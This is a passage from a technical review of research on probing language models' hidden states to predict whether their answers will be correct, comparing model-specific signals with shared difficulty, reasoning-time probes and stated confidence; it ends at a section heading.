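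With equal weight on the two tasks, the first network predicted exposure with 68.4% accuracy, and the second predicted reliability with 74.3%. Always choosing one of the two larger exposure classes would score 40%. A reliability classifier that used only the text of the question and reply scored 54.7%, so the hidden states appear to add information. Giving the first network direct access to the model's weights improved reliability prediction slightly but did not improve exposure prediction overall. These are the best test scores from a single random seed, so they may be somewhat too high.

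Suslov's labels for exposure and reliability have different names but match on 1,998 of the 2,000 questions. The two networks therefore had almost the same task, and the one predicting reliability had more information because it also had access to the reply. Suslov concludes that exposure was harder to predict than reliability, but the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the model has separate signals for having seen a fact and for answering correctly.

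The exposure results show that a model can have a fact without this being easy to detect. The model correctly answered 268 of 269 open questions about people in its training data, but the first network identified only 137 of them as "shown". The network did much better on yes/no questions, perhaps because they state a value that the model can compare with what it memorised. It read only the last layer at the end of the question, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in the middle layers at the end of the name, so a probe there might have detected more.

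The same data could support a better test of whether exposure and correctness are separate. The test set includes 520 yes/no questions about people whose biographies the model never saw. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, the model should get about half of these right by luck. Suslov labelled all 520 "no training evidence", whether the reply was right or wrong. Comparing the right and wrong replies to these questions would show whether the hidden state carries a correctness signal when exposure is fixed.

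The opposite mismatch is harder to study because the model gave only two wrong answers about people it had seen. An earlier version of the model could provide more, since it still missed 7% of the sampled training questions after one pass through the data. But it may have missed some of them because it had not yet retained the fact, so having seen the fact in training would not be enough to show that the model had enough to answer.

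## Predicting a correct answer from the question alone

Suslov could label questions by what the training data contained. Nobody has such a record of the training data behind an ordinary model's general knowledge, so researchers often label each question by whether the model answers it correctly. They then test whether a probe can predict this from the model's hidden state before it starts its answer.

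Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, let the model answer, and graded the answer. They then built a difference-of-means direction w, pointing from the questions the model got wrong to those it got right. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

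s(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the means of the two groups. A positive score puts the question on the side of the right answers.

They built the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on five other datasets without retraining. For comparison, they trained a text classifier on the same TriviaQA labels, giving it only a numerical summary of the question's wording from a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model for its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the AUROC for predicting right answers, as a range over the six models.

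| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, new questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Plain arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (mathematics in words) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

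On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier predicted correctness better than the direction for five of the six models, and a more elaborate text classifier built from decision trees did so for all six. The evidence that the direction captures more than the wording of the question comes from the other datasets. On questions about people and cities, the text classifier predicted much less well, and the direction outperformed it for every model.

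The comparison isn't quite even because a difference-of-means direction is much simpler than the text classifier, and simple detectors may transfer better regardless of what they detect. A fairer test would apply the same method to the hidden states of both the answering model and another model.

Like the unanswerability direction of Lavi and colleagues, this direction ranks new questions much better than it classifies them. For Ministral 8B, the AUROC on cities was 0.840, but classifying with a cutoff chosen on TriviaQA gave an accuracy of only 0.500. Directions built from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, except those for cities and people. This is hard to reconcile with a single correctness direction shared by every dataset.

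### The failure on word problems

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, such as working out how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold half as many in the second month as in the first. The TriviaQA direction was close to chance at predicting which of these problems the model would answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may encode factual and arithmetic correctness separately. But the direction worked well on plain sums, so the presence of numbers in the problems can't by itself explain the failure.

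The prompt may be part of the reason. Its three examples showed only final answers, and the models then solved just 11% to 44% of the problems. To get one right, a model had to do several steps at once, an ability that a direction learned from trivia is unlikely to track. A direction built from GSM8K itself did somewhat better, with accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67 against 0.50.

Probes trained on mathematics can do better still. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict success on three sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The hidden state can therefore carry a signal for success in mathematics, and the failure on GSM8K was a failure to transfer from trivia.

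That signal became harder to read when a model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained in a form the linear probe missed. Longer reasoning may also make the correctness of the answer depend more on what happens after the question.

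Sufficiency hardly varies between mathematics problems, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. If the TriviaQA direction tracks whether the model has the required fact, we would expect it to fail on word problems. But the direction worked on plain arithmetic questions, which are also complete, and this complicates that interpretation. Models may recall small sums much as they recall facts, but the experiment doesn't test that.

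### What a signal before the answer can measure

In *No Answer Needed*, each model always chose the most probable next token, so it always gave the same answer to a given question. The label for expected success was therefore the same as the label for correctness.

Sampling several answers to each question would separate the two labels, but the probe still couldn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. All the answers to a question would share one hidden state and therefore one score, so the AUROC within a question would be exactly 0.5. A signal that precedes the answer can only predict how often the model will answer correctly.

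The forecast might still rest on sufficiency, meaning whether the model has the fact. Some of Mistral 7B's answers about birth years fit this. Among its right answers, the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and some of the lowest were for the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The scores seem to follow how well known the person is more closely than whether the year is right. These are a handful of extreme cases, but they resemble the familiarity signals found in research on names.

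Some models also replied "I don't know" although the prompt told them to give an answer. These questions scored even lower than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. The models answered neither group correctly, so a pure correctness detector would not be expected to separate them. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted the "I don't know" replies as wrong when they built the direction. This shifted the "wrong" mean towards those replies, which may explain some of the separation. Leaving them out of the training data would give a cleaner result. Even then, the direction could reflect a disposition to decline, as with the directions for unanswerable questions.

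### One mechanism for the answer and the forecast

A model could use separate processes to answer a question and to predict whether its answer will be correct, or the prediction could be a by-product of retrieving the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained probes on the last layer's hidden states to predict P(IK), the chance that the model will answer correctly. They then intervened at many places in the model and measured the effect on both the probe's prediction and the model's answer.

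Their main method, causal tracing, takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" In the corrupted run, they replace the input for the name with zeros, so the model can't tell whom the question is about. In the restored run, the name is still missing, but they copy one hidden state back from the clean run.

Let m be the probability of the right answer's first token and p the probe's output. If the answer and the forecast depend on the same places, restoring a state at location ℓ should recover the same share of each:

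(m_ℓ − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_ℓ − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

For example, a restoration that brings the right token halfway back to its clean probability should also bring the probe halfway back. On most questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m across locations.

In a second experiment, Teplica and colleagues zeroed the output of one layer component at a time. The change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy less closely here (median R² of 0.33), but better than expected from shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

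We should expect some of this overlap whatever the mechanism. The probe reads the last layer, after nearly all the processing that produces the answer, so damage to that processing also changes the probe's input. Removing some layers leaves a model unable to write coherent text. Those layers affect both the answer and the probe without having anything to do with confidence.

Restoring the word "Google" in "What is the owner of Google Street View?" made the right answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues left out questions on which the model gave the right first token a probability of 5% or less, which excludes confident mistakes, where confidence and correctness differ most. In one excluded case, about the instrument Terence Blanchard plays, the probe was confident and may have followed the path that led to the model's wrong answer. If so, it measured how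 readily the model retrieved an answer, right or wrong.

The experiments make it less likely that models have a separate component for judging whether they have enough to answer, at least when recalling facts. They don't rule out separate signals for having enough to answer and for being right, because the same components could produce both. The labels also didn't distinguish a model that lacked a fact from one that had it but failed to retrieve it.

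### The model's own knowledge or shared difficulty

A probe can predict success without detecting anything specific to the model. Most models answer questions about obscure people less accurately than questions about famous ones, so a hidden state that encodes obscurity will predict success for all of them. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of P(IK) across two models did not rule this out.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Correctness Models* that models have little private information about their own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do just as well. The similar accuracies are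 therefore weak evidence that the two predictors had equally good information.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason why such comparisons can hide private information. Pairs of the paper's three main models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that detects from model B's hidden states whether B will succeed can therefore also predict whether model A will. On the full test sets, probes on another model's states usually predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own states.

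They therefore trained the probes on all the questions but compared them only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On those questions, a signal that B will succeed no longer helps predict that A will. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a probe on the model's own states than for the best probe on another model's, averaged over layers. It includes Qwen3-32B, a larger model they added as a check.

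| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

The first three datasets test factual recall, including HotpotQA, because the models answered it without its supporting paragraphs. Nine of the twelve differences on these datasets were statistically significant. The model's own states gave no advantage on MATH, a set of competition problems, or on GSM1K, a set of school problems, though each GSM1K comparison had only about 140 to 220 problems.

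The factual advantage is real but small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 was 6.8% of that distance, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. Across the factual datasets, the same calculation puts the models' own probes at roughly 0.49 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on all questions. Disputed questions tend to be borderline and hard to predict, but a drop this large suggests that much of the probes' original skill came from difficulty that the models share.

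The design may also exaggerate the gain. On disputed questions, the outside model succeeds exactly where the target fails, so any information it carries about its own chances of answering correctly pushes its probe towards the wrong prediction. The gain still requires some model-specific information, but part of that information may be the outside model's.

The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15. This fits the idea that the private part of the signal comes from retrieving facts. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, probes on factual questions kept a substantial part of their predictive power, so familiarity with the subject probably accounts for much of the shared part.

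Work on mathematical difficulty seems at first to conflict with the result for MATH. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these human ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast, 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty derived from language models' performance, though on different problems. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiment, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's success also predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the probe detected something other than human difficulty. But different language models may fail on the same problems, in which case another model's hidden states would predict those failures just as well.

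### Predicting failure from other models' failures

Other models' results are a more direct measure of shared difficulty. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word each described. They counted a failure only if the model missed the word in all 21 attempts. Hidden-state probes predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word.

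In Chinese, even a baseline that used simple features such as a word's frequency and length reached 0.73 to 0.75, above every probe. The other models had an advantage over the probe in their comparison, because each had tried the word many times. That comparison shows that shared difficulty could explain everything the probe detects. To find out whether it does, Xia and colleagues would need to test whether the probe improves a prediction that already uses the other models' results.

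Even a clear advantage for a model's own states wouldn't show that the model monitors itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input did about as well. When the labels no longer depended on the text's meaning, the models performed close to chance.

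Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires private information, but that this isn't enough, since every computation in a model uses its hidden states. Introspection in their strong sense also requires a second process that takes the original computation as its input, and separable circuits would be one sign of this. Teplica and colleagues call the circuit overlap they found "uncertainty introspection", but by Singh and colleagues' standard a shared circuit is evidence against introspection.

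Even with these controls, a model's success can be predicted before it answers, and for factual questions the prediction carries over to new topics. Most of this predictive power probably reflects how hard the questions are for models in general. A small part seems specific to the model when it recalls facts, but the mathematics experiments showed no such part. The prediction can still help someone choose which answers to check, though a prediction from another model would often work as well.

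### Answers a model has but doesn't produce

None of these probes had labels for whether the model had the answer. A sufficiency signal should be high when the model has a fact but fails to produce it, and Suslov's data contained almost no such cases. Xia and colleagues' naming failures provide many more possible cases.

One definition described the belief that a country should manage its international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But when given four options, it picked "unilateralism" regardless of their order. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts.

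Models recognised most of the words they had failed to produce, but recognition is weak evidence that they had the word. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right option with a plausible wrong word, models chose that word 28% to 41% of the time. The main test therefore offers no options. After 21 failures, the model makes another 20 attempts, with or without a hint about the first letter (or the first character in Chinese). The table shows how often it then produced the word at least once.

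| Hint | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The gain from the letter was almost the same, at 50.5 points, on the English items that human annotators judged to have only one answer. This suggests that the gain doesn't come mainly from the letter indicating which word the experimenters wanted when a definition fits several.

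The hint might help the model retrieve a word it had linked to the definition, or it might help the model search its vocabulary for a word that fits. To tell these apart, Xia and colleagues also gave the first letters of other real words that fitted the definition. When both words fitted equally well, English models produced the right word 62% of the time and the alternative 33%. This favours retrieval, but the result rests on only 44 words, and the Chinese results showed no clear difference.

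The first letter is information, so one could say that the model lacked enough to answer until it received the hint. Step-by-step reasoning avoids this objection because it adds no outside information. It recovered the word in more of the failures than the same number of plain attempts did, by 31 percentage points in English and 6 in Chinese. The changes to the instructions and reply format may have contributed, but in English many of these models apparently had enough to answer and still answered wrongly.

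The hint had almost no effect on other kinds of fact. For capital cities, chemical elements and products of two numbers, giving the correct first letter or other unit turned 2.0% of failures into correct answers, compared with 1.3% for a wrong one. So the result for words doesn't show that models often hold the facts they get wrong in trivia.

Xia and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether a model had failed on a word it recognised or one it didn't. Because every case was a failure, a signal that only predicts success should be of little use here, while a signal of having enough to answer should help. Across eight tests, only one probe was clearly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62. The English tests had just 18 to 41 unrecognised words per model. Recognition was also a poor label for whether a model had the word, since models given the correct first letter as a hint produced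 49% of the unrecognised English words and 63% of the recognised ones. A probe trained on whether the hint worked would be a better test.

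## Correctness signals during reasoning and after an answer

Before a model answers, a probe on its hidden state can only predict how often the model will succeed. Once the model has written some reasoning or an answer, the hidden state can differ between right and wrong attempts.

Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and then check it or try another method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the hidden state at each intermediate answer indicates that the answer is right. They split the reasoning at such words and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the answer in each piece and compare it with the true one. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether the answer was correct, using the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. Linear probes often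 worked too.

The table gives AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. AIME contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K and MATH, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from mathematics to logic. The AIME column is less reliable because that test had only 30 problems.

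Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model early on MATH. When the model stopped at the first answer that the probe rated at least 90% likely to be right, it used 19% fewer tokens and kept its accuracy of 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%. With similar token use, the model scored about 82.5% when it stopped after a fixed number of answers and 87.4% when it used the probe.

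A rule based on the model's own output would be a harder comparison. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) describes one such rule, HALT-CoT, which stops reasoning when the model's probabilities for its next answer are concentrated enough. It saved 15–30% of tokens on GSM8K and kept accuracy within about 0.4 points of full reasoning. The dataset is different, but savings of this size evidently don't require a probe.

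### Enough reasoning and a right result

The labels in this experiment record whether the current answer is right, not whether the model has reasoned enough. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of seven $12 tickets plus a $9 fee. A model that writes "12 × 7 = 84, and 84 + 9 = 94" has reasoned enough but has the wrong answer. A model that immediately guesses $93 has the right answer without the reasoning. A probe trained on correctness should score the guess higher, while a probe for sufficient reasoning should score the worked solution higher.

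The token savings don't even show that the probe can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one on the same problem. For example, a model might solve 80 easy problems on its first attempt and then keep checking, but get 20 hard ones right only on its last attempt. A probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would stop the model after its first answer on the 80 easy problems and never stop it early on the 20 hard ones, saving many tokens without losing accuracy.

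David's own experiment gives an idea of how much difficulty can contribute. Qwen3-8B attempted 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, and a linear probe on the first four tokens of its reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. Among the easy problems alone the figure was 0.77, and among the hard ones 0.72. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so 72.6% of its right answers and 18.0% of its wrong ones came from easy problems. A detector that knew only which group a problem belonged to would therefore score

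AUROC = ½ (1 + 0.726 − 0.180) ≈ 0.77.

Difficulty also varies within each group, so it may explain part of the 0.77 and 0.72. Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so much of what the probe detects presumably comes from the question.

### Comparing two answers to the same question

A probe can't use question difficulty to tell a right answer from a wrong one when both answer the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this comparison as well as the usual one across questions. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers to each of several hundred logic questions, in which the model must decide from given facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

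Earlier versions of this work probed the reasoning up to the line where the model gives its final answer. Kirin then found that 56% of the answers in one set had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe might only have been checking a finished answer. The revised experiment uses the first 48 tokens of reasoning and leaves out any attempt that has already stated an answer.

On the first set of questions, the probe predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But a baseline using only the length of the required proof and the length of the prompt reached 0.686. Kirin therefore ran a second set of questions with more measures of difficulty in the baseline, and repeated the test on GSM8K and on a sibling model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

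| Test | Across questions: AUROC of probe | Across questions: gain over token probabilities and difficulty | Same question: right answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, first set | 0.758 | +0.073 (−0.014 to 0.162) | 68% (60 to 76) |
| Logic, second set | 0.683 | +0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) | 71% (65 to 77) |
| GSM8K | 0.632 | +0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) | 53% (45 to 61) |
| Logic, sibling model | 0.653 | +0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) | 57% (46 to 67) |

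Across questions, the hidden states may add a little to what difficulty already predicts, but every interval includes zero. Within questions, only the logic results for Ouro-RLTT are clearly above chance. The other two come from just 253 and 102 pairs of answers and don't rule out a modest effect.

Within questions, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to answer too soon, which is closer to not having reasoned enough than to being wrong. In 78% of the pairs in the second logic set, the wrong attempt reached its final answer sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, and only 52 pairs had the opposite timing.

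Much of the signal is also available in the visible text. On the 73 pairs that Kirin held out for testing, a simple classifier using only the words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 74% for the probe.

Token limits can distort the correctness labels in experiments like these. When Kirin allowed 224 tokens for a GSM8K solution, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be read were correct. Many of the solutions first labeled as errors were unfinished. David allowed 512 tokens, so unfinished solutions may also affect those results, especially on hard problems.

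The looped design also let Kirin track a correctness signal across the model's repeated passes over the same text. A probe ranked finished answers written by others. At layer 8, it put one of the best candidates first 40% of the time after one loop, 56% after two and 63% after three, compared with 28% by chance. After the first loop, a probe trained on shuffled labels did almost as well as the real one, so there was little signal to detect yet. Kirin found a similar signal in an ordinary model, so looping isn't necessary for it.

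None of this shows that the model uses the signal. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's own weights and the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and none consistently raised accuracy. But the steering directions came from older probes, and some of the tests were very small.

### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

A probe trained on correctness can't show whether the reasoning so far is enough to answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this more directly in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They gave a model each question twice, once telling it to reason step by step and once telling it to give only the answer. They then replaced the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt with a single hidden state from the reasoning and let the model answer. If the answer was right,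 they labelled that reasoning state successful.

They repeated this for every token of the reasoning on 25 tasks. On average, 17% of states succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen2.5 7B. The label is causal because it records what the model does with the state, regardless of how the original reasoning ended. A state from a chain that ended in a wrong answer can still succeed. In that case, the model would have had enough to answer but answered wrongly.

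The percentages don't measure how much of the reasoning holds enough information. Without any copying, the direct prompts produced right answers 46% and 52% of the time, so copying a state made a right answer less likely on average. A failed state may still contain everything the model needs, because a state from the middle of a sentence may make the model continue that sentence, and Mehrafarin and Konstas counted a reply without a readable answer as a failure.

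Success is also ambiguous because the model can still use the question, so the copied state might supply the solution or only prompt the model to work it out. Lucky guesses can also count as successes. On tasks with two possible answers, 46% of Qwen's states succeeded, compared with 22% on the others. With about 185 states per question in Llama, at least one is likely to produce the right option by luck, so it means little that nearly every question had a successful state.

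Linear probes distinguished successful from unsuccessful states with a mean AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. Success is more common early in the reasoning, but probes that could learn only the success rate at each position scored 0.55 and 0.53. Position alone therefore does not explain the higher scores, although detecting easy questions could have contributed to them. Probes also worked to some extent on tasks they had not been trained on, with mean AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.63.

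A further experiment compared states from the same chain. For each question, let c⁺ be the mean of the successful states and c⁻ the mean of the unsuccessful ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along one of these means, or along

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻,

while keeping its length the same. The table gives mean accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
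|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards c⁺ | 80% | 82% |
| Rotated towards d | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated towards c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

Difficulty can't explain the gap between c⁺ and c⁻, because both belong to the same question. But the experimenters used the answer key to choose the states in c⁺, all of which they had already seen produce the right answer. On a multiple-choice question, c⁺ could be little more than an average of states that make the model write "C". This helps explain why rotation beat ordinary reasoning, and the method can't be used on new questions because it needs the answer key.

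The last row of the table is more informative about whether a general signal exists. If a single direction both represented having enough to answer and made the model answer well, averaging over a task should have preserved it. The average direction gave no improvement, even on the questions used to build it. A state's success seems to depend mostly on the content of the particular question. A general "enough" signal could still exist alongside that content, and the transfer between tasks gives some support for one, but adding it would not give the model the solution it lacks.

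### Whether a right answer is still reachable

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3 models at regular points on hard mathematics problems and ran 8 or 16 continuations from each point to measure how often they still reached the right answer. They treated the right answer as out of reach once this success rate was 10% or lower and stayed there for the rest of the attempt.

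This gives an estimate of expected success that changes as the model reasons. It doesn't show that the reasoning so far is enough to answer, because the continuations may add essential steps. It is useful for separating wrong answers into those where the model could never reach the right answer, those where it became unable to partway through, and those where it still could throughout.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether final answers were right, then examined its misses, the wrong answers to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of being right. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81% of wrong answers where the model had lost the solution partway, and a similar share where the solution was never within reach. It missed only 47% where a right answer was still reachable. A signal for expected success should instead be higher for attempts that could still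 succeed. The probe may partly detect whether the model has settled on an answer, since a model that could still reach a different answer may look less settled even though its prospects are better.

The probe's overall AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used text features such as how often the model checked or reversed its work. Here too, text features predicted errors nearly as well as hidden states did.

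A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, ranked the failures differently. When comparing an attempt that had lost the solution with one that could still reach it, the first probe scored the lost attempt higher 76% of the time, and the second probe did so 40% of the time. The same hidden states can therefore support either ordering. The two probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the change of labels may not fully explain the difference in ranking.

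### Reading the answer itself

After a model has answered, a probe can use the hidden state at the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that how well a probe predicts errors depends heavily on which token it uses. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the important token is the last one in "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the end of the reply. On a set of mathematics questions, the AUROC was 0.72 at the end of the question and 0.92 at the answer. So the answer adds information that was not available from the question, particularly in mathematics.

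Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that the probe rated most likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including ones where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Question difficulty can't explain a choice among answers to the same question, so this is some of the better evidence for a correctness signal separate from difficulty.

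That signal was not general. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten datasets, most scored above chance on unfamiliar data but rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. Those that did better were mainly tested on datasets that call for skills similar to those in their training data, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness, which fits the poor transfer from mathematics to logic that Zhang and colleagues found.

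### Telling a right answer from any answer

A direction built from answers can easily capture the wrong property. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, showed this with two difference-of-means directions for multiple-choice questions. Each used fifty labelled questions. One direction points from the question with no answer to the question with the right answer. The other points from the wrong answers to the right one. For a single question, the two are related by

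h(right) − h(none) = [h(right) − h̄(wrong)] + [h̄(wrong) − h(none)],

where h̄(wrong) is the mean hidden state over the wrong answers. The first bracket is the difference between right and wrong. The second is the change that comes from adding an answer at all, even a wrong one. Because adding any answer changes the hidden state in a very consistent way, the second bracket can dominate.

Armstrong and colleagues answered each new question by scoring the options along a direction and choosing the highest-scoring one. These are their results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options.

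| Model | Probability of the answer text | "An answer is present" direction | "The answer is correct" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The first direction did little better than guessing in two of the models, as we would expect if it detects only that there is an answer. At one layer of Llama, however, the two directions were almost identical, and the first scored 58.0%, the best result for that model.

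Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect. But they took the model's choice to be the option whose text it assigned the highest probability. That probability also depends on the text's length and how common its wording is, and the model scored each option without seeing the others. A model that saw all the options and replied with a letter might do much better. Some or all of the gap between internal information and outputs may therefore come from a poor way of asking the model for its answer. The same problem may also have widened the gap between probes and reports on context sufficiency.

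The two directions still show how an experiment could mislead. An experimenter who compares reasoning from before and after the model reaches an answer may find a direction that represents whether an answer is present, and mistake it for one that represents correctness or sufficient reasoning.

Some recent experiments find that hidden states add little to a strong baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden states with a baseline built from the models' outputs. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. On a second task, where errors were references to identifiers that don't exist, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the baseline was already close to perfect.

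In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. The paper contrasts this with abstention, which the model itself determines, so its hidden states must encode it at some point. Whether an answer is right depends on the world, and a model can produce a wrong answer by the same process as a right one. For example, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports a kind of fabricated answer whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers, so standard detectors fail on it. Controls that use another model's hidden states, like the controls run on factual questions, would show how much of the remaining signal is specific to the model that gave the answer.

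## Stated confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, but most users can only ask the model how confident it is. The number it gives might depend more on commit-readiness, the model's disposition to stand by an answer it has given, than on how likely the answer is to be right. Users naturally take "90%" to mean that nine such answers in ten are right.

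*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how closely a model's stated confidence follows its decision to stand by an answer and how closely it follows whether the answer is correct. The experiment has three steps, each a separate request to the model. First, the model answers a question under a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining. Next, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Finally, it sees the question and answer again and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The usual prompt for this last step includes a false warning that some questions have no correct option.

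For comparison, Kumaran computed log-probability confidence from the model's raw scores ℓ for the answer options. The confidence in the chosen option ŷ is

softmax(ℓ / T)_ŷ,

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature T, fitted on separate questions, brings these probabilities as close as possible to the model's actual accuracy.

The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, all answering without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, which covers hard factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions on science and mathematics. In these tests, each SimpleQA question had four options.

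### The decision–truth gap

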